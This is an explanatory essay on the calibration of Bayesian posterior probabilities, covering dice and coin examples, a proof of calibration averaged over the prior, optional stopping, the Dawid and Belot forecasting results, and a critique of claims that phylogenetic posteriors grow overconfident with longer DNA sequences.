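# Are Bayesian posterior probabilities calibrated, does more data make them overconfident, and what follows for confidence reports from AI systems

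## What does it mean for a posterior probability to be calibrated?

Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to each conclusion it draws from data. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the conclusions are true, so that nine in ten of the conclusions given a probability of 90 per cent are right. Biologists use Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees, and they have disagreed about whether the probabilities are calibrated even under ideal conditions. In 2004 Huelsenbeck and Rannala simulated DNA sequences on known trees, analysed them with the same model that had produced them, and concluded that the probabilities were calibrated. Morrison (2010), in *Bayesian posterior probabilities*, interpreted the same results as showing that the probabilities were slightly too high, by a margin that grew as the sequences got longer.

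The second reading would be surprising if true. People normally trust a method more when it has more data, but on Morrison's account the stated probabilities drift further from the true frequencies as data accumulate. The question applies beyond biology to any system that reports probabilities for its own conclusions, including AI systems. It is also easy to get confused about, because people use "calibrated", "overconfident" and "the model is correct" in more than one sense.

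### From prior to posterior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the data come in, and a likelihood, the probability of the data under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for each hypothesis and rescales the products to add up to one. The results are the posterior probabilities, or posteriors.

Huelsenbeck, Ronquist and colleagues, in *Reverend Bayes meets Darwin*, illustrate the rule with a box of 100 dice, of which 90 are fair and 10 are biased towards high numbers. A biased die shows a one with probability 1/21, a two with probability 2/21, and so on up to 6/21 for a six. Someone draws a die at random and rolls a four and then a six. A fair die gives that pair with probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, a biased one with probability 4/21 × 6/21 = 24/441, which is 1.96 times as large. The prior probability of a biased die is 1/10, from the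 contents of the box. So

P(biased | four, six) = (24/441 × 1/10) / (24/441 × 1/10 + 1/36 × 9/10) = 0.179.

The rolls favour the biased die, but fair dice are so common in the box that "fair" remains much the better bet.

### Stated probability against frequency true

The posterior of 0.179 is right if the die is biased in 17.9 per cent of the cases that produce these rolls. In a million repetitions, each with a fresh draw from the full box and two rolls, about 900,000 draws produce a fair die, and about 25,000 of those dice show a four and then a six. The other 100,000 or so draws produce a biased die, and about 5,440 of those dice show the same rolls. Biased dice therefore make up 5,440 of about 30,440 cases, or 17.9 per cent, which matches the posterior.

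A reliability diagram makes this comparison for all the stated probabilities at once. The analyst collects many conclusions whose right answers are known, sorts them into bins by stated probability, and plots one point per bin, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of conclusions that were true on the vertical axis. For a calibrated method the points lie on the diagonal, except that chance can shift them noticeably. For 100 intervals that each have a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, *How to Validate a Bayesian Evolutionary Model* (Mendes, Bouckaert and colleagues, 2024) gives 90 to 99 as the range in which the number of successes should usually fall.

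Overconfidence means stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the actual frequencies justify. Suppose an analyst mistakenly enters every roll of the die twice. Bayes' rule then squares the likelihood ratio, so rolls that warrant a posterior of 0.9 for "biased" give 0.999, and rolls that warrant 0.01 give about 0.001. On the diagram, the first error puts a point below the diagonal at the right-hand end, because only 90 per cent of the dice labelled 0.999 are biased. The second puts a point slightly above the diagonal at the left-hand end.

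A calibrated procedure need not be informative. Cockayne, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated*, point out that a procedure which ignores the data and always returns the prior is calibrated. For the box of dice, it would give each die a 10 per cent probability of being biased, whatever the rolls, and 10 per cent of the dice would indeed be biased. Such a procedure lacks sharpness, the closeness of the stated probabilities to 0 or 1. Analyses that do use the data can lack it too. King (2026), in *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods*, tested software that dates the splits in a family tree, using a model of the Indo-European languages. The posteriors for several quantities, such as the rate at which new lineages arise, barely differed from their priors after King added simulated data, but they were still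 well calibrated.

More data usually make posteriors sharper, and sharpness alone is not overconfidence. A hundred rolls of a biased die will usually push the posterior probability that it is biased above 0.99, and a posterior of 0.99 is accurate if 99 per cent of the dice with that posterior are biased. Similarly, posteriors that crowd towards 1 with long DNA sequences would not on their own support Morrison's reading. Morrison argues instead that the gap between stated probability and frequency, which is the distance from the diagonal, widens.

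### Evolutionary trees as hypotheses

The dice have two hypotheses. An evolutionary tree has many more, but the rule is the same.

The data are DNA sequences from several species, aligned in a table with one row per species and one column per position, so each column holds the nucleotides (A, C, G or T) that the species have at corresponding places. The number of columns, called the sequence length, measures the amount of data. Researchers usually want to infer the branching order, meaning which species share a more recent common ancestor with each other than with the rest. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas have three possible branching orders, depending on which two are the closest relatives. Each branching order counts as a hypothesis with its own posterior because at most one can be true and each predicts somewhat different patterns in the columns.

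The number of hypotheses grows fast with the number of species. For s species, Huelsenbeck and colleagues give the number of rooted trees (trees with a marked common ancestor) as (2s − 3)! / (2^(s−2) (s − 2)!), which is 3 for three species, 105 for five and more than 34 million for ten. Analysts typically give each possible tree the same prior probability.

Calculating the probability of the data requires a branching order, branch lengths, and a substitution model. Branch lengths give the expected number of changes per position along each branch, and the substitution model sets the rates at which one nucleotide turns into another. The simplest common model, Jukes–Cantor, has a single rate for every kind of change. The general time-reversible model allows different rates for different changes, and analysts often combine it with an allowance for positions that evolve faster or slower than others.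 The likelihood of one column is a sum over every combination of nucleotides that the unseen ancestors might have carried, of which there are 16 for three species. The calculation assumes that positions evolve independently, so the likelihood of the whole table is the product of the column likelihoods. Each further column therefore adds a little evidence, as each further roll of a die does.

The branch lengths and substitution rates are unknown, so they get priors too, and the analysis averages the likelihood of each branching order over all their possible values. Exact calculation is usually impractical, so programs approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a long random walk through trees, branch lengths and rates. The walk is designed to spend time at each tree in proportion to that tree's posterior probability, so the share of time it spends there estimates that probability.

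Biologists often care less about a whole tree than about a clade, which is an ancestor and all its descendants. The posterior of a clade is the sum of the posteriors of the trees that contain it. Calibration applies to clades too. As Mendes and colleagues use it, true clades should make up 10 per cent of the clades with a posterior of 0.1, 20 per cent of those with a posterior of 0.2, and so on.

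### Averaged over the prior, or at a fixed truth

The million draws from the box mixed fair and biased dice in the same proportions as the prior. A method that passes this kind of test has calibration averaged over the prior, meaning that its probabilities are right across many cases whose true answers come from the prior used in the analysis. A test of calibration at a fixed truth instead holds one true answer fixed, varies only the data, and measures how often the method is right. Statisticians call this coverage when it applies to intervals, though some authors, including Mendes and colleagues, also use that word for the average over the prior.

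A method can have the first property without the second, as the dice example shows. With only two rolls, even a pair of sixes raises the probability of a biased die to only 0.246, so every analysis favours "fair" with a posterior of at least 0.75. Across the whole box, that conclusion is right 90 per cent of the time, and the posteriors for "fair" average exactly 90 per cent. But if we repeat the two-roll analysis only on biased dice, it is wrong every time, with at least 75 per cent confidence. On fair dice it is right every time, although its confidence is always a little below 100 per cent.

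The analysis is correct, because someone who does not know which die came out of the box can do no better than to take into account how common each kind is. Susko (2008) makes the same general point about evolutionary trees, that posteriors are not supposed to have a 5 per cent error rate when the data come from fixed parameters. Susko adds that researchers may still want to know how posteriors behave in that case, which seems fair, since a biologist studies one particular history.

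Tree simulations have produced the same pattern. In *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, Kolaczkowski and Thornton (2009) drew four-species trees at random, taking branch lengths from the prior used in the Bayesian analysis, and sorted the results by the shape of the true tree. They compared the analysis with maximum likelihood, which picks the best-fitting branch lengths instead of averaging over them. The Bayesian analysis chose a wrong tree more often than maximum likelihood when the long branches led to species that were not closest relatives, and less often when they led to closest relatives. Averages over the whole collection hid both effects. Kolaczkowski and Thornton consider this a bias. The probabilities are right for a user whose trees resemble the whole collection, but not for one who works mainly on trees whose long branches lead to species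 that are not closest relatives.

An average can also hide such differences within a single tree. The blog post *two well calibrated cases* (2014) describes a method for predicting a trait, such as body size, in every ancestor on a tree. The method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 95 per cent of the time on average, but only 87 per cent of the time for one ancestor and more than 95 per cent for others. The post acknowledges that it cannot fully explain why these deviations cancelled.

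### What "the model is correct" contains

*Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the guide to the statistical software Stan, shows from the rules of conditional probability alone that posteriors are calibrated when averaged over the prior. People often shorten this result to "posteriors are calibrated if the model is correct", which combines four conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold. The likelihood has to be right, the prior has to match the way true answers arise, the true hypothesis has to be among those compared, and the computation has to be exact.

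In biology, a "correct model" often means only that the likelihood is correct. Morrison's statement that the analysis matches the simulation, for example, refers to their substitution models. The two sides do agree that posteriors come out much too high when the analysis uses a simpler substitution model than the one that generated the sequences. A model is misspecified if its likelihood cannot reproduce the process behind the data, and comparing several such models does not help. *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident* reports that when the candidates are all wrong to nearly the same degree, the Bayesian method tends to favor one strongly and reject the others.

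A wrong prior can make posterior probabilities miscalibrated even when the likelihood is correct. An analyst who believed that half the dice in the box were biased would raise the probability of bias from 0.5 to 0.66 after seeing the four and the six, but only 17.9 per cent of the dice that gave those rolls would be biased. The dice are an easy case because the contents of the box are known. Huelsenbeck and colleagues note that any particular prior would be much harder to justify without a physical account of how the die was chosen. Biologists have no such account for evolutionary trees. Equal probabilities for all branching orders and the usual priors on branch lengths are chosen for convenience, since nobody has counted how often each kind of tree occurs in nature.

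The third condition fails if the box also contains dice loaded towards low numbers but the analyst compares only "fair" and "biased high". The two posteriors still add up to one, so when the die is loaded low, all the probability goes to two false hypotheses. For trees, the standard example is the star tree, in which all the lineages split at the same moment. No branching order is then true, so an analysis that compares only branching orders cannot give a correct answer, however good its substitution model is.

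Finally, calibration depends on the computation. The theorem concerns the exact posterior, but users see a program's approximation of it. An MCMC run may be too short, get stuck among similar trees, or use code with an error in it. Agreement between several independent runs is only partly reassuring because, as Mendes and colleagues warn, they can all settle on the same wrong distribution.

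## Why is an exact Bayesian posterior calibrated at every amount of data?

Counting dice shows that a posterior is calibrated in one example. A few lines of algebra prove the general result for any amount of data, provided that the prior, the likelihood, the list of hypotheses and the computation are all correct.

### The identity and its proof

Suppose that each trial in a long series draws a true hypothesis from the prior, then a data set x from the likelihood under that hypothesis. Let H be one of the hypotheses, and let A be the collection of all data sets for which Bayes' rule gives H a posterior probability of exactly q. The claim is that H is true in a fraction q of the trials whose data fall in A.

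By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and x) = P(H | x) × P(x) for any data set x. For every x in A the posterior P(H | x) equals q, so P(H and x) = q × P(x). Adding this up over all the data sets in A gives

P(H and x in A) = q × P(x in A),

and dividing both sides by P(x in A) gives P(H | x in A) = q, which is the claim.

The proof holds for any number of observations in x, whether x is one roll of a die or a million columns of DNA. Collecting more observations changes which data sets belong to A and how often they occur, but not the share of them for which H is true. The same steps show that in a bin on a reliability diagram, which pools data sets with slightly different posteriors, the share of true hypotheses equals the average posterior.

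For a quantity such as a branch length, the argument usually uses intervals. The guide to Stan notes that a parameter value drawn from the prior is also a random draw from the posterior given the data simulated from that value. It must therefore fall inside a 90 per cent posterior interval 90 per cent of the time. Programmers use this fact to test inference software. The blog post *Bayesian Posteriors are Calibrated by Definition* gives the same derivation but cautions that analysts almost never believe their model truly generated their data, and even less often believe they have the "true" prior.

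### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the two are equally likely beforehand. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. With d more heads than tails, the odds are 1.5^d. Six heads in ten tosses give d = 2, so the odds are 2.25 to 1 and the posterior probability of 0.6 is 2.25/3.25 = 0.692.

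We can check this by counting the results of tossing 10,000 coins of each kind ten times each. Six heads and four tails can come in 210 orders, so a 0.6 coin shows six heads with probability 210 × 0.6^6 × 0.4^4 = 0.2508, and a 0.4 coin with probability 210 × 0.4^6 × 0.6^4 = 0.1115. About 2,508 of the 0.6 coins and 1,115 of the 0.4 coins therefore show six heads. The fraction of these 3,623 coins that are 0.6 coins is 2,508/3,623 = 0.692.

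The posterior depends only on d, so a lead of two heads gives 0.692 however many tosses there were. Repeating the count with other numbers of tosses confirms this.

| Tosses | Heads for d = 2 | 0.6 coins with this result, per 10,000 | 0.4 coins with this result, per 10,000 | Share that are 0.6 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3,600 | 1,600 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 6 | 2,508 | 1,115 | 0.692 |
| 100 | 51 | 152.0 | 67.6 | 0.692 |

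Getting 51 heads in 100 tosses is as good evidence for the 0.6 coin over the 0.4 coin as getting 6 in 10. In 100 tosses, a 0.6 coin averages 60 heads and a 0.4 coin averages 40, so 51 is an unlikely result for either, but the 0.6 coin is still 2.25 times as likely to produce it. Having exactly two more heads than tails becomes rarer as the number of tosses grows. After 1,000 tosses, it happens with about one 0.6 coin in 20 billion.

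Confident posteriors become more common as the number of tosses grows. A posterior above 0.95 for either coin requires at least eight more heads than tails, or the reverse. About 4.8 per cent of ten-toss trials reach that lead, and the favoured coin is the right one in 96.5 per cent of them. With a hundred tosses, about 91 per cent of trials reach it, and the favoured coin is right in 99.6 per cent of them. In both cases, the average posterior for the favoured coin in these trials equals the share in which it is right. More tosses therefore cause no overconfidence, as long as every coin is one of the two kinds. If someone tosses a fair coin, neither hypothesis is true and the proof does not apply.

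### What the analyst should expect from the next observation

The expected value of the next posterior for the favoured hypothesis equals the current one, even if confidence tends to grow with data. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

After six heads in ten tosses, the posterior probability that the coin's chance of heads is 0.6 is 9/13, or 0.692. The probability of heads on the next toss is 9/13 × 0.6 + 4/13 × 0.4 = 7/13, or 0.538. A head would raise the posterior to 0.771, and a tail would lower it to 0.6. The expected posterior after the next toss is therefore 0.538 × 0.771 + 0.462 × 0.6 = 0.692, the same as the current posterior.

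The possible changes in the probability need not be equal in size. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) compares the hypothesis that a success has probability one half with the hypothesis that its probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Five successes in a row raise the probability of the second hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.84. A sixth success, which has a probability of 0.80, would raise it by about 0.06, and a failure would lower it by about 0.24. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss cancel, so the expected change is zero. This is true for any number of further observations, from one to 100 billion.

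This bears on the claim that overconfidence grows with data. An analyst who expected more data to lower a posterior of 0.9 on average would already have a reason to state less than 0.9. An exact posterior leaves no such reason, because it already accounts for everything the model implies about future data.

The analyst can still learn from data because the average is taken over their uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. *Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2022) explains that the posterior of the true hypothesis rises on average. In the example, the expected next posterior for 0.6 is 0.703 if the coin is a 0.6 coin and 0.669 if it is a 0.4 coin. Weighting these by the analyst's current probabilities for the two coins, 9/13 and 4/13, gives 0.692 again. For three or more hypotheses, Hart and Rinott construct coin-tossing examples in which, under a fixed truth, the expected posterior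 of a false hypothesis falls and then rises many times before it approaches zero.

### Stopping when the answer looks clear

So far the number of observations has been fixed in advance. But researchers often look at their results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear, a practice called optional stopping. With conventional significance tests, this makes false positives more common. *Optional stopping* (Rouder, 2014) simulated researchers who collected up to 25 observations and stopped as soon as the result was significant at the 5 per cent level. When there was no effect, they reported one about 11.5 per cent of the time.

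Posteriors remain calibrated under optional stopping, on average over the prior. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) gives a short proof that amounts to applying the identity above to data sets of different lengths. A stopping rule uses the data so far to decide whether to continue, so it determines which sequences can be final data sets. It does not change the relative probability of a given sequence under the two hypotheses, so it does not change the posterior. The proof then groups the final sequences by their posterior, as before, regardless of length.

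The posterior stays calibrated even if the experimenter stops only on getting the result they want. Suppose the experimenter wants to announce that a coin is a 0.6 coin, and keeps tossing, without limit, until heads lead by eight, which gives a posterior of 0.962. Every 0.6 coin eventually reaches that lead. A 0.4 coin reaches it with probability (2/3)^8, or 3.9 per cent, and otherwise the experimenter tosses forever. With 10,000 coins of each kind, the experimenter makes 10,000 correct announcements and about 390 wrong ones. The fraction correct is 10,000 out of 10,390, or 0.962, which matches the posterior.

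Rouder's simulations show the same thing with less extreme stopping rules. Rouder generated data with either no effect or an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and collected observations until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or the sample reached 25. About 58 per cent of runs reached 10 to 1. Among runs with the same stated odds, the ratio of runs generated under one hypothesis to runs generated under the other matched those odds, up to simulation error. This was also true of the runs that stopped on a significance test.

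### Why default priors can break the guarantee

Rouder's simulations drew the truths from the prior. Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald, two of the three people behind the proof, object that this is often unrealistic. In *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2020), they look at default priors, which researchers adopt for convenience or good mathematical properties rather than because anyone believes them.

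De Heide and Grünwald's main example is a test of whether a new fertiliser changes the average height of wheat. The standard Bayesian test gives the effect size a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. When they drew effects from that prior, the posterior odds were calibrated with and without optional stopping. They then fixed the effect at 30 centimetres, with a standard deviation of one metre between plants, and drew only the data at random. With ten observations per run, the posterior odds were slightly off. When they stopped each run once the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations, the odds were badly off, and runs that stopped early had posterior odds well above the observed ones.

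This is calibration at a fixed truth, which the identity does not guarantee. It guarantees calibration on average over the prior, which is useful only if that average is of interest. De Heide and Grünwald point out that, for a crop that normally grows to two metres, a standard Cauchy prior gives a probability of more than 1 in 20 that the fertiliser adds six metres or more. Nobody thinks that fertilisers are like that, so calibration over a population of such fertilisers is of little use. The prior causes the problem here, and optional stopping makes the results more sensitive to it.

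The problem is worse when the prior depends on the design of the experiment. One popular regression method, for example, bases the prior for a fertiliser's effect on the doses given to all the plants. Suppose a researcher plans 40 pots but looks at the results after 23. The prior for 23 pots differs from the prior for 40, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either. Calibration averaged over the prior then has no clear meaning, because nobody knows which prior to draw the true effect from until the experiment is over. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) similarly notes that the martingale property holds if the analyst uses one prior throughout, but need not hold if the prior changes with the sample size.

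The issue matters for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, report that many commercial platforms use posteriors in a way that gives no control over error rates. With a flat prior, which treats enormous differences as no less likely than tiny ones, stopping when the posterior for "B is better" passes 0.95 gives exactly the same results as repeatedly checking a conventional test. Schultzberg and Frånberg rank the alternatives by how well they control errors, and say that the right choice depends on which risks a company needs to control. The strongest guarantees come from estimating the prior from past experiments, including the share of changes that had no effect, and using the Bayes factor, the ratio by which the data have shifted the odds, to decide when to stop.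 Estimating the prior this way makes it more plausible that true effects are distributed as the prior describes. The method needs about 200 past experiments, and it can fail if those on record are mainly successes.

Drug regulators are cautious for similar reasons. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance emphasises simulating how often a Bayesian trial design would lead to a wrong conclusion, although in some cases it allows designs without a conventional limit on false positives.

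### Dawid's theorem about forecasters

The identity concerns many separate cases, each with its own randomly drawn truth. A weather forecaster has only one sequence of days, and each forecast uses data from the days before it. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a similar result for this setting. It applies to any coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities all come from a single probability distribution.

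Every day the forecaster states a probability of rain for the next day. Someone selects days for a test, using any rule that relies only on information available before each day. The rule could pick every day, days after rain, or days with a forecast close to 30 per cent. Dawid's theorem is that as the number of selected days grows without limit, the difference between the share of those days that are rainy and their average forecast approaches zero, with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution.

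The proof again uses martingales. Each day's error is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the forecast. Given what the forecaster knew the day before, the expected error is zero, and selecting days in advance doesn't change that. Dividing the error on the nth selected day by n and adding up the results therefore gives a martingale. Its expected square never exceeds π²/24, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 1/4 and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. A martingale whose expected square is bounded converges to a limit, which implies that the average error on the selected days converges to zero.

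Dawid found the result troubling because it means that a coherent forecaster gives probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, whatever the record so far. Suppose a forecaster names a median temperature for each day, and for years the actual temperature has exceeded it on 80 per cent of days. Because each forecast is a median, the forecaster must still give a probability of one half to the next day's temperature exceeding the forecast. Adjusting the forecasts because of the poor record would be incoherent unless the original distribution already allowed for it. Yet real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and many Bayesians accept what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that one should not give probability zero to something that could happen. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own distributions as provisional, as a hospital would treat a diagnostic program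 it is ready to replace, and accepted that this is incoherent.

In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but did not share the worry about it. He argued that a complete distribution must specify in advance how the forecaster would respond to every possible record, including a bad one, so a forecaster who had one would have no reason to abandon it. He added that people cannot specify such a distribution. His argument seems to answer Dawid's puzzle for an ideal forecaster. It also supports Dawid's practical advice, because the distributions people actually use are incomplete and may need replacing.

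Dawid also described a case in which the forecasts are calibrated in fact, not just in the forecaster's opinion. If the model includes the true process, and the prior rules out none of the processes in the model, then under mild conditions the forecasts approach the true probabilities. For example, someone who keeps tossing a coin with a 0.6 probability of heads becomes nearly certain that the probability is close to 0.6, forecasts heads accordingly, and sees heads about 60 per cent of the time.

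### Belot's objection

Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, argues that Dawid's forecaster is far too confident. Belot considers all possible infinite records of snowy and snowless days, and requires only that forecasts match frequencies both on days with a forecast of at least 0.5 and on days with a forecast below 0.5. It was already known that no method can do this for every record, because an adversary who sees each forecast can make it snow whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and prevent snow otherwise. Belot proves that the records on which a given method fails are, in one mathematical sense, typical.

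The sense comes from topology. A set of records is nowhere dense if any finite beginning can be extended to a longer one that no record in the set shares. A set is meagre if it is the union of a finite or infinite list of such sets, and topologists regard meagre sets as small. Belot uses a game to show that the records on which a forecaster is calibrated form a meagre set. Two players take turns extending a record by as many days as they like. The second player always chooses weather against the forecast, and continues until the average error is at least 0.25 in size on either the high-forecast days or the low-forecast days. The second player can do this on every turn, whatever the first player does, so the average errors never settle at zero on both kinds of day. A theorem about such games then implies the result. Belot concludes that Bayesian rationality requires people to be certain of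 success at a task where failure is typical.

The usual reply is that these failures have a total prior probability of zero, even though they are typical in the topological sense. Dawid had already said this about an earlier result by Mark Schervish. Brian Skyrms made a similar point about convergence to the truth, which Zaffora Blando recounts in *Pride and Probability*. He argued that the probability is the agent's own degree of belief, so an agent who gives a set probability zero already believes that the truth lies outside it. The reply settles the matter for calibration averaged over the prior, because a simulation that draws its truths from the prior has zero probability of producing one of Belot's records, and the outcome of a coin toss doesn't depend on the forecast.

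The reply is less reassuring about the prior itself, because someone who doubts a prior will not be comforted by the probabilities it assigns. Zaffora Blando notes that this is why Belot prefers topology, which does not depend on anyone's beliefs. But topology is a strange guide to what will happen. For a fair coin, the sequences in which the share of heads approaches one half also form a meagre set, even though they have probability one. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022), a response to a parallel argument by Belot about convergence to the truth, objects that the topological standard would itself require extreme prior opinions about long-run frequencies. Belot sees no special problem for working statisticians, and aims his argument at the view that rationality requires Bayesian updating.

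## Did simulated evolutionary trees show overconfidence that grows with sequence length?

An exact posterior cannot become overconfident as data accumulate if the likelihood, the prior and the list of hypotheses are all correct. If Morrison read the simulations correctly, then one of the three was wrong or the program did not compute the exact posterior. Otherwise, the excess he saw arose by chance.

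### The 2004 simulations

In *Frequentist properties of Bayesian posterior probabilities of phylogenetic trees* (2004), as Morrison describes it, Huelsenbeck and Rannala generated aligned sequences under either the Jukes–Cantor model or the general time-reversible model with rate variation across positions. They analysed each alignment under several substitution models, sometimes using the model that had generated the data, sometimes a simpler one and sometimes a more complex one. They drew a reliability diagram for each combination.

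In what Kolaczkowski and Thornton call a "Bayesian simulation", each replicate starts with a tree and branch lengths drawn at random from the distributions that the analysis uses as its priors. Huelsenbeck and Rannala ran this kind of simulation, so their study tests calibration averaged over the prior. Morrison doesn't mention how the true trees and branch lengths were chosen, although the theorem applies to these simulations only because the priors match too.

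Huelsenbeck and Rannala found that posterior probabilities were calibrated when the model used in the analysis matched the one that generated the data. When the analysis model was too simple, the posteriors were, in the worst case, nearly twice the frequency with which the inferences were correct. A model without rate variation across positions underestimates how often two lineages independently arrive at the same nucleotide at a fast-evolving position, so it counts some of these coincidences as evidence of common ancestry.

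When the model was too complex, the posteriors were slightly too low. This error is milder because the general time-reversible model includes Jukes–Cantor as the special case in which all rates are equal. It can therefore fit the data, but its prior spreads probability over unequal rates that never occurred in the simulation. As a result, the analysis allows for more coincidences than there were and draws weaker conclusions from the same sequences.

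### Morrison's graphs

Morrison's first complaint is that a deviation of 0.03 or 0.05 is hard to see on a graph whose points lie close to a diagonal from 0 to 1. He subtracted the true frequency from the posterior and plotted the difference, so that calibrated results would scatter around a horizontal line at zero. He took his points from the published graphs, which sort the simulation results into 20 bins by posterior probability.

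In the new graphs, the posteriors were about right when the true frequency was close to 0 or 1, and slightly too high in between. For sequences generated and analysed under Jukes–Cantor, a one-sample t-test on the differences in the 20 bins gave t = 2.3 and P = 0.031. The average excess was about half the standard deviation of the differences across bins. If the true average were zero, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 3% of the time.

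Morrison then compared three sequence lengths, from 100 to 1,000 positions, using the general time-reversible model with rate variation both to generate and to analyze the data. The excess appeared at true frequencies between about 0.3 and 0.9 and was larger for longer sequences, with a maximum of 0.05 at 1,000 positions. A two-sample t-test of the difference between 100 and 1,000 positions gave t = 2.3 and P = 0.027. That P-value corresponds to 38 degrees of freedom, which is consistent with counting each of the 40 bins as one observation.

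A thousand nucleotides is only the length of an average protein-coding sequence, so he expected many real data sets to show a larger excess, and he advised biologists to assume that posteriors are generally too optimistic. At 100 positions, the maximum excess was also twice as large under the more complex model as under Jukes–Cantor, so he suggested, as an untested hypothesis, that complexity might make the problem worse. He also called his first t-test rough and said it would be better to test the original data than the 20 bins.

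The same paper replots results for the bootstrap, an older measure of support. The bootstrap builds many trees, each from a new alignment of the same size as the original, made by drawing the original's columns at random with replacement. The support for a clade is the share of these trees that contain it. Huelsenbeck and Rannala had concluded that the bootstrap is too conservative when its assumptions hold. Morrison found that bootstrap support was too high for true frequencies below a crossover point and too low for those above it. The crossover was at about 0.3 with matching models and at about 0.8 when the analysis model was too simple. In another group's simulations, the errors grew with the number of positions.

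The bootstrap's gap, which widens with more data, is less puzzling than the result for posteriors, because no theorem says that bootstrap values should match the frequency of true clades. There is such a theorem for posteriors, so a gap there needs a special cause. *Some things you probably don't know about the bootstrap* (2014), a post on Morrison's blog that reuses these graphs, explains that the bootstrap was designed to show what would happen if someone repeated the study. Biologists who read its values as probabilities of being right are using it for something else.

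### How much scatter to expect

Morrison did not calculate how far the points would fall from zero by chance. If a bin contains n trees, each with probability p of being the true one, the share of true trees in the bin has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 trees at p = 0.5 this is 0.05, the same as the largest excess in his graphs. Even if every posterior were exact, at least one of ten 100-tree bins between 0.25 and 0.75 would show an excess of 0.05 or more about 80 per cent of the time. Reducing the standard error at p = 0.5 to 0.01 would take 2,500 trees in the bin.

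*Some things you probably don't know about the bootstrap* applies the same formula to bootstrap samples and gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points for 100 samples when the true value is 95 per cent. The graphs of posteriors need similar margins, but Morrison doesn't give them or the number of trees in each bin.

The scatter should also grow with sequence length, because longer sequences push most posteriors towards 0 or 1 and leave fewer trees in the middle bins. For example, with the coins that have a 0.4 or 0.6 chance of heads, about 2,007 of 10,000 trials with ten tosses each end with five heads and a posterior of exactly 0.5. With 100 tosses each, only about 103 trials end with a posterior of 0.5. The standard error of the observed share at that posterior therefore rises from 0.011 to 0.049, although the analysis is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

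The numbers will differ for trees, but the direction is the same. If a study simulates the same number of alignments at each sequence length, the largest deviations from the diagonal will be in the middle of the graph for the longest sequences, which is where Morrison found them.

Morrison's choice of horizontal axis adds to the confusion because it lets chance alone create a downward slope. The plot shows each difference against the share of true trees in the bin. Morrison assumed that this share varies little by chance, but it is the noisy quantity, while the posteriors in a bin are known. Suppose the trees in a bin have an average posterior of 0.5. If by chance only 45 per cent of them are true, the point moves left to 0.45 and up to +0.05. If 55 per cent are true, it moves right to 0.55 and down to −0.05. Plotting the differences against the posterior would avoid this artefact. The slope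 does not affect the t-tests, which use only the vertical differences.

The t-tests have a different weakness because they weight every bin equally. A bin with 25 trees near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.1, and one with 10,000 trees has a standard error of 0.005, but each contributes a twentieth of the average. The average excess therefore depends mostly on the noisiest points. It is a poor measure of how far off the posterior of a typical tree was, because most trees lie in the bins at the ends, where even Morrison found the posteriors about right.

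None of this fully explains why the deviations were mainly upwards. Chance scatter is as likely to lower a point as to raise it, even in sparse bins. The links between trees from the same data set don't explain it either. If one tree is true the others must be false, so errors in opposite directions tend to occur together, and the average over bins should be closer to zero than with independent bins. Taken at face value, P-values of 0.031 and 0.027 from two independent tests combine to about 0.007 by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling tests.

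That figure overstates the evidence, though, because Morrison seems to have chosen the tests after looking at the graphs and could have reported others. The four simulations with matching models allow four tests against zero, and the three lengths allow three comparisons. Two results near 0.03 out of seven or so are still somewhat unusual. But the claim they are meant to support contradicts a theorem, and it would take much stronger evidence to show that the posteriors were wrong even though the theorem's conditions held. The results better support a more modest claim, that something in the simulation or the computation may have been slightly off.

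### The errors must cancel somewhere

For each data set, the posteriors of all the trees add up to one, and exactly one tree is true. The sum of the posteriors over all data sets therefore equals the number of true trees. So if a graph includes every possible tree for every data set, the errors in the bins, weighted by the number of trees in each, cancel exactly. This holds for any method whose probabilities add up to one, even one with a badly wrong model.

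If posteriors are too high in the middle bins, they must then be too low by a matching amount elsewhere, but this can be very hard to see. Suppose there are 1,000 data sets and 105 possible trees, as for five species with a marked ancestor, and that 300 trees fall in the bins between 0.3 and 0.9, with posteriors that are too high by 0.05 on average. Those bins contain 15 fewer true trees than their posteriors imply, so the other bins must contain 15 more. If the lowest bin holds about 104,000 trees, 15 more true trees there would raise its share of true trees by only 0.00014. On Morrison's graphs, this point would appear exactly on the line.

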